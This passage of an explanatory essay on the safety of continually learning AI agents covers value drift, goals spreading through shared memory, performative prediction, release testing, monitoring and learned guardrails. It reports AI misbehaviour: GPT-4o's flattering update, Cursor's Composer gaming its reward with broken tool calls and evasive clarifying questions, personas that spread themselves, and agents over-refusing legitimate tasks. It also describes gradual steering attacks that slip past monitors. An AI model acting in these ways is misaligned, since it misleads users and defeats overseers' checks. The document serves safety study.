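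To do complicated work, an agent has to ask whether its intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Subramani and colleagues expect that it may come to ask the same about its main goals. For example, it may have to decide what to do when honesty and helpfulness conflict, or when its developer gave no guidance for a situation. Some developers also encourage such reflection. In the document that sets out Claude's values, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine those values and genuinely endorse them.

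Reflection may lead to what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they go from everyday moral intuitions to being utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare. A change in beliefs can have a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, and argued that it therefore makes little sense to care only about one's own future.

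A continual learner can save a conclusion it draws from one conversation. Suppose an assistant decides, after a difficult conversation, that honesty should always come before kindness, and saves this as a general rule. The rule could then affect every later conversation, including ones where the assistant's developer would have wanted a gentler answer.

Agents can save conclusions, but the claim that reflection will change their main goals is conjecture. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another post in the series, discusses two objections to it. Agents may reflect only on strategies, or their original training may give them values good enough that reflection changes them little. The post suggests testing the claim by training a model to have different goals in different contexts, then giving it a task where those goals conflict. Researchers could also let a model repeatedly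 revise a list of principles and see whether it stops making changes.

#### Spread between copies

Many copies of an agent may share a memory, as Claude Code agents do when they use the same instruction file for a project. A goal that one copy writes into shared memory could influence the others. Alex Mallen argues that goals involving long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. These goals could become common even if they were rare at first.

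Less direct forms of spread have already occurred. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online, which then recreate the persona in other chats. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on experiments in which models picked up violent tendencies from other models' training data, although the data contained no references to violence. These experiments are evidence that traits can spread through shared training without a reader noticing anything in the data. They are weaker evidence about shared notes, because they changed the models' weights. Nobody has shown harmful goals spreading by themselves through the shared memory of working agents.

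Subramani and colleagues worry most about a combination of all three, in which an agent could pick up a bad tendency from its job, turn it into a general goal through reflection and pass it on through shared memory. Each step is uncertain, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. But the sequence could start in any of the copies that share a memory, and only one of them has to complete it.

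### Keeping changes small and readable

Subramani and colleagues consider these risks much more serious when updates are unreadable and can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. They would prefer agents that keep their memories as text, explain in words how they use them and let people edit them. Most learning wouldn't have to change the weights. Some of it could go into a rewritten system prompt, which people can read, as with GEPA.

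The experiments with memory suggest that being able to read an agent's memories isn't enough to catch problems. A reader of the refund agent's notes could probably spot the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. But the memories in Zhao and colleagues' study were individually harmless, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved every one. To find the problem, a developer would have to test the agent with the memories loaded. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent that stored its personality in files could reproduce itself without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about shared memories that nobody can read.

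They think AI companies are fairly unlikely to offer agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. But open-weight developers may do so, and if those agents prove much more capable, other companies will be under pressure to follow. Limiting how much each update can change an agent would reduce the risk without ruling out weight changes.

Another proposal is to repeat character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving. For example, a company could give an agent a small amount every day before putting it back to work. Shao and colleagues' study offers some support, since safety training recovered about three quarters of a small loss of safety. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, and found that the models could look well aligned on standard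 questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training. A company that relies on repeated training should therefore also test the agent on prompts from its actual job.

### How continual learning could help alignment

Continual learning could also make it easier to correct an agent. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could teach it the right response within hours instead of waiting for the next model. Subramani and colleagues think this might be more robust than adding another instruction to the system prompt. But methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well. Zhao and colleagues limited the damage to safety by adding memories of refusals, but this also made the agents refuse legitimate tasks, so a quick correction needs its own tests.

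With a readable memory, monitors could see not only what an agent is doing at the moment but also what it knows and which lessons it has drawn over several months. One commenter on the main post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it tells people, because it is harder to fake. That seems plausible for an agent that doesn't know anyone reads its notes, but a capable agent might find out.

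Memory could also improve an agent's explanations of its own actions. When somebody asks why it deleted a file, a model may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning and so have to guess. An agent with a detailed record could look up the reason, but its answer would help only if the record were accurate and the agent reported it honestly.

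## When the agent influences what it learns from

An online shop's agent might forecast next week's sales of a kettle and buy advertising in proportion to the forecast. Suppose 100 people a week would buy the kettle without advertising, and the advertising bought for every 100 kettles forecast brings in 50 more buyers. If the agent starts with a forecast of zero and uses each week's sales as its next forecast, weekly sales go from 100 to 150 to 175. The agent's own forecasts caused this increase. The regime is the same, because customers respond to advertising as they always did. A change detector such as CUSUM may well raise an alarm anyway, and the agent may wrongly conclude that kettles have become more popular.

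*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant high interest because its model predicts a default, and the high interest makes a default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. Hardt (2026) points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that drivers who follow a traffic app's advice may jam the road it recommended. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a language-model agent can influence its data because users react to what it writes and because it chooses some of its next inputs, for example by deciding which tool to call.

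### When repeated retraining settles

Machine learning theory usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ<sub>t</sub>)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

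ε < γ/β

Here, changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, the sensitivity. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data move by one unit, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For the squared error of a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the kettle example, with sales in hundreds,

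next forecast = 1 + s × current forecast

where s is the number of extra sales per kettle in the forecast, and ε is the size of s regardless of its sign. With s = 0.5, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2. That is the only forecast that comes true, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With s = 1.2, they are 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and each step is 20% larger than the last. A real shop would eventually run out of customers or advertising money, but perhaps only after ordering far too many kettles.

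A navigation app has a negative s, because drivers avoid a road when the app forecasts a delay there. With s = −1.2, its successive forecasts of the delay, in minutes above or below usual, would be 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49. The swings grow, and a change detector could wrongly flag them as a series of sudden regime changes.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions doesn't hold. The loss of a large neural network generally doesn't meet the condition of positive minimum curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a language model will converge.

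A stable model isn't always the most accurate. Suppose a model forecasts that a customer will renew a subscription with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model forecasts 75% and 75% of customers renew. Its average squared error is 0.1875. If the model forecast 83% instead, only 77% would renew, but its error would fall to 0.183 because outcomes further from 50:50 are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues make this point with a biased coin, and prove that under their conditions the stable model and the most accurate model are close together when the model has little influence on the data. Ordinary retraining treats each round's data as given, so it doesn't search for the more accurate model. An agent rewarded for accuracy over many rounds might find it, and would then have an incentive to make people more predictable.

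### Damping the loop

A penalty on large forecasts can prevent them from growing without limit. Hardt adds δ × forecast² to the loss, which divides every new forecast by 1 + δ. With s = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecasts settle at 333 kettles, which leads to 500 sales. The forecasts are then always too low, but a product with twice the underlying demand still gets twice the forecast. Hardt concludes that retraining can rank items by quality even if clicks depend 90% on how a platform displays them and only 10% on quality.

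That conclusion requires every product's sales to respond equally strongly to its forecast. Suppose 200 people a week would buy a toaster without advertising, and its s is 0.5. Under the same penalty, its forecast settles at 200, below the kettle's 333, although twice as many people want the toaster. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, but they don't guarantee the right ranking when products differ in this way.

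Another option is to keep old data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a wider range of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. An equal mix of the last two rounds' data dampens the navigation app's swings, but it doesn't stop the kettle forecasts from growing at s = 1.2.

Old data can also slow the recovery from a bad start. Hardt considers a language model that trains partly on its own output. If each training set is 10% fresh text from people and 90% output from the latest model, the error falls below a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. If the developer instead adds new text in the same proportions to a pool that keeps all earlier text, the error after t rounds shrinks only roughly in proportion to t<sup>−0.1</sup>, and a tenfold reduction takes on the order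 of ten billion rounds. Both results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round.

### Finding the cause of a change

If nothing else is changing, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure how strongly the agent influences its data. Hardt divides the second change in the forecast by the first. Forecasts of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 change by 0.5 and then 0.25, so s = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. But if another 25 people a week start wanting the kettle for their own reasons before the last round, the forecasts are 1, 1.5 and 2. The ratio is then 1, which wrongly suggests a loop that never settles.

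Chance makes this harder. If sales are high one week by luck, the next forecast is too high, the shop advertises more, and sales really do rise. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate how such errors carry over from one round to the next. In the kettle example, the variance of the forecast eventually reaches 1/(1 − s²) times the variance from one week's noise. With s = 0.9, an interval meant to contain the stable forecast 95% of the time contains it only about 61% of the time if it accounts for only one week's noise. Gao and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in several experiments, including one with a language-model system that routes requests and learns from the responses its choices produce.

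An ordinary change detector can't distinguish an outside change from one that the model caused. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) separate the two by deliberately varying the predictions. For a while, their method ignores the model and predicts "yes" for one group of cases and "no" for another, swapping the predictions each time a set number of cases has passed. If predictions influence the data, a group should grow or shrink depending on which prediction it receives. An outside change usually wouldn't follow the swaps.

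The method worked well in simulations when the influence was strong. But it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, even though Gower-Winter and colleagues had set their statistical test to a 1% significance level. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. ADWIN, a standard detector, found most of the changes the model caused but couldn't identify their cause. Another, which flags rising errors, missed all of them because a self-fulfilling prediction can make a model look more accurate.

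Making wrong predictions on purpose is unacceptable in many jobs, such as deciding who gets a loan. A cheaper option for the shop is to keep advertising constant in a few randomly chosen towns. If kettle sales rise there too, the agent's forecasts probably aren't the cause.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model try too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

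OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer if approval makes up less than 40% of the reward and the flattering one if it makes up more. A modest change in how the signals are weighted can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to prefer.

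The update passed OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But that trial also used thumbs ratings as one of its measures, so it was a poor way to check whether the ratings rewarded the wrong thing. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

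Outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also withdrew the update within days, so the episode doesn't show what many rounds of training on such ratings would do. Ratings can also reward more harmful behavior than flattery. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that violated its safeguards.

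### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model should make one only if p is above 0.25.

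After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If it had as many opportunities to make suggestions as before, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Tab's choices also determine what it can learn, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a loop in which a model samples some groups less and less until they disappear from its training data. If Tab became too cautious in a rare programming language, it would get little feedback to correct this. But the training method relies on some randomness in the model's behaviour, which makes Tab less likely to stop making suggestions in that language altogether.

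Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions, and Cursor checks the result for regressions before release. Updates can come every five hours, which matters because the feedback should come from the same version that Cursor is training. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

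Composer also exploited its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made a broken tool call. Such calls avoided the negative reward that a normal attempt at a hard task could earn, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Someone who saw only that decline might have concluded that users had started sending vaguer requests.

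Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but it depends on users noticing the problem. Code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a project for years and count as a success, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model. Cursor describes exploits that it caught, but this is little evidence of how many it missed. Cursor also expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, although each judgement should be more informative because the user sees a complete result.

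### Deliberate steering

Some users may try to change a learning system on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a series of requests that each seem harmless could gradually shift what a model refuses to do. A filter that examines one request at a time would miss this. Ordinary work can cause similar drift, so a measurable change in behaviour doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

Detecting manipulation is hard even when all the training data are in one file. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI auditor for companies that let customers train a model on their own data. They tested it on eight malicious training jobs and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. Every example in the malicious files looked harmless alone, so ordinary content filters missed the attacks. The table gives the share of audits of malicious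 jobs that the auditor flagged, at a false alarm rate of 1% on the harmless jobs.

| What the auditor could use | Detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models from before and after training | 1.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| Both, plus summaries of the file, adapted safety tests and code | 56.2% |

The best result is fragile because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, that setup catches only 6.2% of malicious jobs, though a simpler combination of tools still catches 45.3%. A 1% rate would also be a burden in practice. If one training job in 1,000 were malicious, there would be about 18 false alarms for every malicious job caught.

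An agent that learns from live use leaves an auditor with less evidence. The relevant inputs may be spread over months and mixed with those of many honest users. The auditor may also have no clean earlier version to compare against, because the agent was already changing. A developer who trains in batches can save and audit each one, but auditing them separately won't reveal a pattern that only emerges across batches. Egler and colleagues did not test a system that keeps learning.

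Users can also try to steer a system by giving dishonest ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that defences for stored ratings have mostly dealt with random errors, and proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of deliberately reversed ratings. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study people who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. They prove that, in the worst case, one such person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that removes every incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction with k raters, or 20% with five.

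Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. If five people honestly rate an answer 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the average is 6.8 and the median is 7. If the last person exaggerates their rating to 10, the average rises to 7.2 but the median stays at 7. Their method applies the median to estimates of what each rater values. Under fairly strict assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. But a median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, so honest users with unusual needs lose influence along with the dishonest ones.

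## Releasing updates within limits

A developer can keep an agent's behaviour fixed while it collects experience, and turn that experience into an update from time to time. The update can consist of new weights, memory entries or a rewritten prompt. This delays learning by hours or days compared with letting the agent change with every conversation, but it gives the developer several chances to stop a bad update.

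| Step | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Collect experience | Loss of the original records, which the developer needs to trace a fault | Situations the agent avoided, mistakes nobody noticed |
| Screen it | Private data, openly harmful examples, many reports from one account | Examples that are harmless alone but harmful together |
| Update a copy | Failed training runs, before they affect anyone | Changes in behaviour that training scores don't measure |
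| Test the copy | Lost skills, weaker refusals | Behaviour that appears only in untested situations |
| Release it to a few users | Crashes, broken tools, changes that users dislike | Rare harms, and changes that users like, such as flattery |
| Watch it | Gradual decline, changed conditions | Harm that nobody reports or measures |
| Roll back | Further harm from the bad version | Payments sent and files deleted before the rollback |

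A trial with a few users can't replace deliberate safety tests. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, a trial of 100,000 conversations contains about ten. If an update doubled the share of such requests the agent complies with from 1% to 2%, the agent would still most likely comply with none of the ten, so the trial would probably miss the change.

Rolling back also takes more than reloading old weights. The developer has to remove any notes and training examples the bad version produced. If conditions have changed since the last good version, going back restores outdated knowledge. An agent that returns to its state before the database migration will query the old price column again. Developers can reduce this problem by storing current facts separately from learned behaviour, so they can roll back one without the other.

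### How many prompts a safety test needs

Suppose the original version complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the developer wants to notice if an update raises this to 2%. The number of test prompts needed for each version is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.645 limits the chance of flagging an unchanged version to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 1,800. A test with only 200 prompts would produce about four harmful answers after the rise, but an unchanged version would produce four or more about 14% of the time.

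The original version never changes, so the developer can measure it once with a very large set of prompts. Each new version then needs only about 800 prompts. These should differ from one another, because the developer would learn little about other requests by repeating 100 prompts eight times.

Detecting smaller rises takes far more prompts, about 6,100 per version for an increase from 1% to 1.5%. A developer might therefore accept any update that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last one. But 30 such updates can raise the compliance rate from 1% to 16% while each stays within the limit. At Cursor's fastest pace, one update every five hours, that would take about six days. The developer should therefore compare every version with the original, which limits the total increase to half a point. Comparing it with the previous version as well helps show which update caused a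 change.

The original version is a good standard for refusals but a poor one for facts and skills, which are supposed to change. A developer can keep the safety standard fixed and update the other tests as conditions change.

Repeated tests also produce more mistakes. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 30 independent tests of unchanged versions have a 79% chance of producing at least one. A developer who keeps retraining until a version passes can also approve a bad one. If each of five bad versions independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%.

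### Monitoring that stays valid at every check

After release, a developer may check the results every hour, which makes false alarms even more likely. If the error rate hasn't changed and the developer runs an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 100 checks, it is about 37%.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives a new interval after each result, with, for example, a 95% chance that every one of these intervals contains the true value. The developer can therefore check the results and stop at any time. The guarantee comes from the same kind of bound as CUSUM's. However, the intervals are wider than ordinary ones, at least 1.5 times as wide with one standard method.

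Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used confidence sequences to monitor a fixed model while its data changed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended the method to models that change during use. Their monitor raises an alarm when

L<sub>t</sub> > U + ε

Here L<sub>t</sub> is a lower bound on the changing model's average error since release, U is an upper bound on the original model's error in its original test, and ε is the increase in error the developer will tolerate. The comparison is always with the original model, so a series of small declines can still trigger an alarm. In most of the experiments, ε was five percentage points and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

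The basic version needs to know which live answers are wrong. When nobody provides that information, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty instead. In its simplest form, their bound is

error rate ≥ share of live answers that are uncertain − share of original test answers that were uncertain but right

If these shares are 22% and 4%, at least 18% of the live answers are wrong. This lower bound can fail if the model becomes unsure of many more correct answers. Learning can also make a model more confident overall, so the monitor resets its cutoff for "uncertain" after every update, using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data.

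Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on image classifiers that adapt to new images without correct labels. On images with heavy noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for each method in the main comparison, and it raised none on unchanged data. It also detected a model that had collapsed to giving the same answer for every image. But for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was a poor signal, and the researchers had to use a different one.

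The monitor can be slow to react after a long period of low error. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% over its first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. Its average error since release takes another 3,333 cases to pass 15%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. CUSUM avoids this delay because its score can't fall below zero. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's delays may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest accepting a weaker guarantee against false alarms.

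Measuring a language-model agent's uncertainty is unlikely to reveal behavioural drift, because an agent that has become willing to write malware may do so confidently. The developer would need people or another model to judge a random sample of conversations, and could then apply a confidence sequence to those judgements. The guarantee also holds only if cases are independent, and they aren't when users react to the agent's earlier answers.

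### Whether regular resets still help

*RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) found that every method it tested for continually adapting image classifiers collapsed in some settings and ended up worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked better.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer methods. The table gives average accuracy on three long sequences of images whose damage, such as noise or blur, changes gradually. The frozen model averages 17.3%.

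| Adaptation method | No added resets | Regular full resets | Partial resets when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| EATA | 29.8% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| CMF | 30.3% | 34.6% | 38.0% |
| ROID | 34.3% | 35.1% | 38.8% |
| PeTTA | 21.8% | 21.7% | 23.4% |

Regular resets still help methods that would otherwise collapse. On the hardest sequence, they raised CMF's accuracy from 0.9% to 15.0%. They do little for ROID, which already stays close to its original weights by mixing them into its current ones. In a version of the hardest sequence where the damage changed at unpredictable times, resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

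Lim and colleagues propose partial resets. When the model's answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes, their method restores only the layers nearest the output, or more layers if the concentration is severe. A penalty also pulls important weights back towards values that worked earlier.

Keeping some of what the model has learned is especially useful when old conditions return. In one test, four kinds of image damage repeated 20 times. With regular full resets, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the last. With partial resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

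These classifiers learn from their own guesses, so one mistake can lead to the next. An agent that gets outside feedback may need fewer resets. A sensible way to reset such an agent is to retrain the original model on all the screened experience instead of updating the latest version again. This removes errors that built up across updates, but any bad examples that passed the screening will affect the model again.

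### The X-15 crash

Engineers designing adaptive controllers faced these problems decades earlier. The X-15 was an experimental rocket plane that flew from thin air near the edge of space down into dense air, where its controls had much more effect. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its gain (how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error). *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until signs of instability appeared, then lowered it. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two.

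On 15 November 1967, a motor in an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems during the climb. The aircraft later drifted off its heading and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the MH-96 then began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

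According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. It also concluded that the adaptive controller then caused the aircraft to break up. The board's two main recommendations were to show the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for vertigo, neither of which concerned the controller.

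In a later NASA review, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr put more weight on the organisation's failures to test the experiment's equipment under flight conditions and to warn Adams when faults appeared. They agree that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and note that the controller was known to oscillate near maximum gain. Switching it off would probably have prevented this. Adams was supposed to do so when he took manual control, but he apparently forgot under an extremely high workload.

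Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident by making one control surface lose 80% of its effect. Their modern adaptive controller recovered, and they conclude that it would have kept all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the simulation covers one kind of fault and leaves out the confusion in the cockpit and on the ground.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving an adaptive flight controller. NASA chose a fixed controller with a limited adaptive part for its Space Launch System rocket. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested this design on an F/A-18 jet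 over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories, according to *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (NASA, 2015).

### Why untested parameters wander

The X-15's controller failed within seconds, but an adaptive controller can also go wrong slowly. Suppose a controller models an aircraft's response as θ times the control input. The true θ is 2, and a faulty sensor adds 0.1 to every measurement. In steady flight the input stays at 0.01, so the measured response is 2 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12. The controller adjusts θ to reduce its prediction error, which reaches zero at θ = 12. If the pilot then makes an input of 1, the model predicts a response of 12, but the sensor measures 2.1.

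To prevent this, the inputs must keep testing the parameters, a condition that engineers call persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it for a list of inputs φ. There must be a time span T and a positive number α such that, from every starting time t,

∫<sub>t</sub><sup>t+T</sup> φ(τ)φ(τ)<sup>T</sup> dτ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. With one parameter, the left side is the total squared input over the time span. At an input of 0.01 it is 10,000 times smaller than at an input of 1, so even a small sensor error can push θ a long way. With several parameters, the inputs must test every combination of them. In the parcel example, foreign parcels alone don't meet the condition, because they test only the sum w + v.

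*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts how engineers had proofs of stability by the 1970s, then realised that the same algorithms could fail because of outside disturbances or effects missing from the model. Engineers developed remedies in the 1980s, and *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The table shows four of these remedies applied to the example, starting from the correct θ = 2. The last two pull parameters towards zero in their textbook versions, but here they pull θ towards its tested value of 2, with a strength of σ = 0.01.

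| Remedy | θ after long steady flight | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – |
| Dead zone: ignore errors of 0.1 or less | 2 | Needs a known limit on the noise, and ignores small real changes |
| Projection: keep θ between 1 and 3 | 3 | Needs sensible limits in advance |
| σ-modification: constant pull | 2.1 | Keeps pulling when the tested value is out of date |
| e-modification: pull proportional to the error | 3 | Can work poorly with large, oscillating disturbances |

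The constant pull does little harm when the data are informative. If the true θ changes to 4 and the pilot makes inputs of 1, the controller settles at 4.08 with the pull and 4.1 without it.

In Emami and colleagues' aircraft simulations, the dead zone and both kinds of pull made control slightly worse when the parameters were not drifting. In a larger network whose weights drifted without these remedies, they prevented the drift. NASA and Boeing also tried such remedies on an F-15B with a neural network that learned in flight. In the first tests, the network improved pitch control after simulated structural damage, but it occasionally contributed to rolling oscillations when there were control-surface faults. The engineers then added dead zones and a term that shrinks the weights, among other changes, and later results were considerably better.

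Another method, concurrent learning, trains on recorded data along with current data. Like replay in a neural network, it keeps testing the model on situations that no longer occur. For some systems, engineers can prove that the parameters converge even if the inputs were varied enough only for a limited time.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

Ordinary work rarely tests an agent's refusals, so it resembles steady flight. To supply those tests, the developer can include in every round of training some requests that the agent should refuse. The other remedies also have counterparts. As with a dead zone, an agent can wait for several observations before it changes a rule. A penalty can keep its weights near those of the original version.

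The X-15 also shows the risk of relying on a busy person to switch off a learning system. An automatic rollback after a serious alarm would avoid this risk, provided the earlier version still works under current conditions.

Flight controllers differ from language-model agents in other ways too. A flight controller's error is measured many times a second against a precise description of how the aircraft should respond, but no instrument measures whether an agent's answer is harmful, and nobody can specify the right answer to every request. Many flight controllers also have few enough parameters for engineers to choose sensible limits, whereas a language model has billions, and a small change in its weights can greatly change its behaviour. Limiting how far the weights move therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on harmful behaviour, so the developer still has to test the behaviour itself.

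### Guardrails that learn from user reports

Some developers add a guardrail, a separate model that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's actions. Organisations differ in what they consider acceptable, so the guardrail may need to learn too. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guardrail's weights fixed and has it learn written rules from user reports of the guardrail's mistakes. The system collects reports during the day, then rebuilds the rules from all reports so far for use the next day.

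Reports are rare and sometimes wrong, so a broad rule takes effect only after enough of them support it. With s supporting and c contradicting reports, the system models the rule's reliability with a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. It uses the rule only if there is at least a 95% chance that the reliability is above 55%. After four supporting reports and no contradictions, the chance that the reliability is below 55% is 0.55⁵ = 5.03%, just above the 5% limit. After five, the chance is 2.8%, so the rule takes effect. If one report contradicts the rule, about seven must support it.

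Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent tasks. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and both wrong approvals and needless refusals lower the score.

| Guardrail | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
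| Broad rules without an evidence threshold (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The threshold helped most when some reports were wrong. With 20% wrong reports, removing the threshold lowered LiSA's score to 0.854. With correct reports, the threshold made almost no difference on average, and most of LiSA's advantage over ReasoningBank came from narrower rules for cases where similar requests had different right answers.

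Requiring five reports protects the system less than it might seem to. When the system writes a new broad rule, it counts every report from that day with the same verdict as support, even reports about something else. The narrow rules have no threshold, and a single wrong report close to a correct one can create them. The errors in the experiment were also random, whereas a group of users could agree to send the same false report. A developer could require supporting reports to be about the same kind of request and to come from different users, and could test each day's rules against a fixed set of cases before using them.

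## Testing and regulating a system that will change

A safety test before release describes the version tested. If the agent learns afterwards, the test results become less and less informative about the agent people use. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this decline to a half-life.

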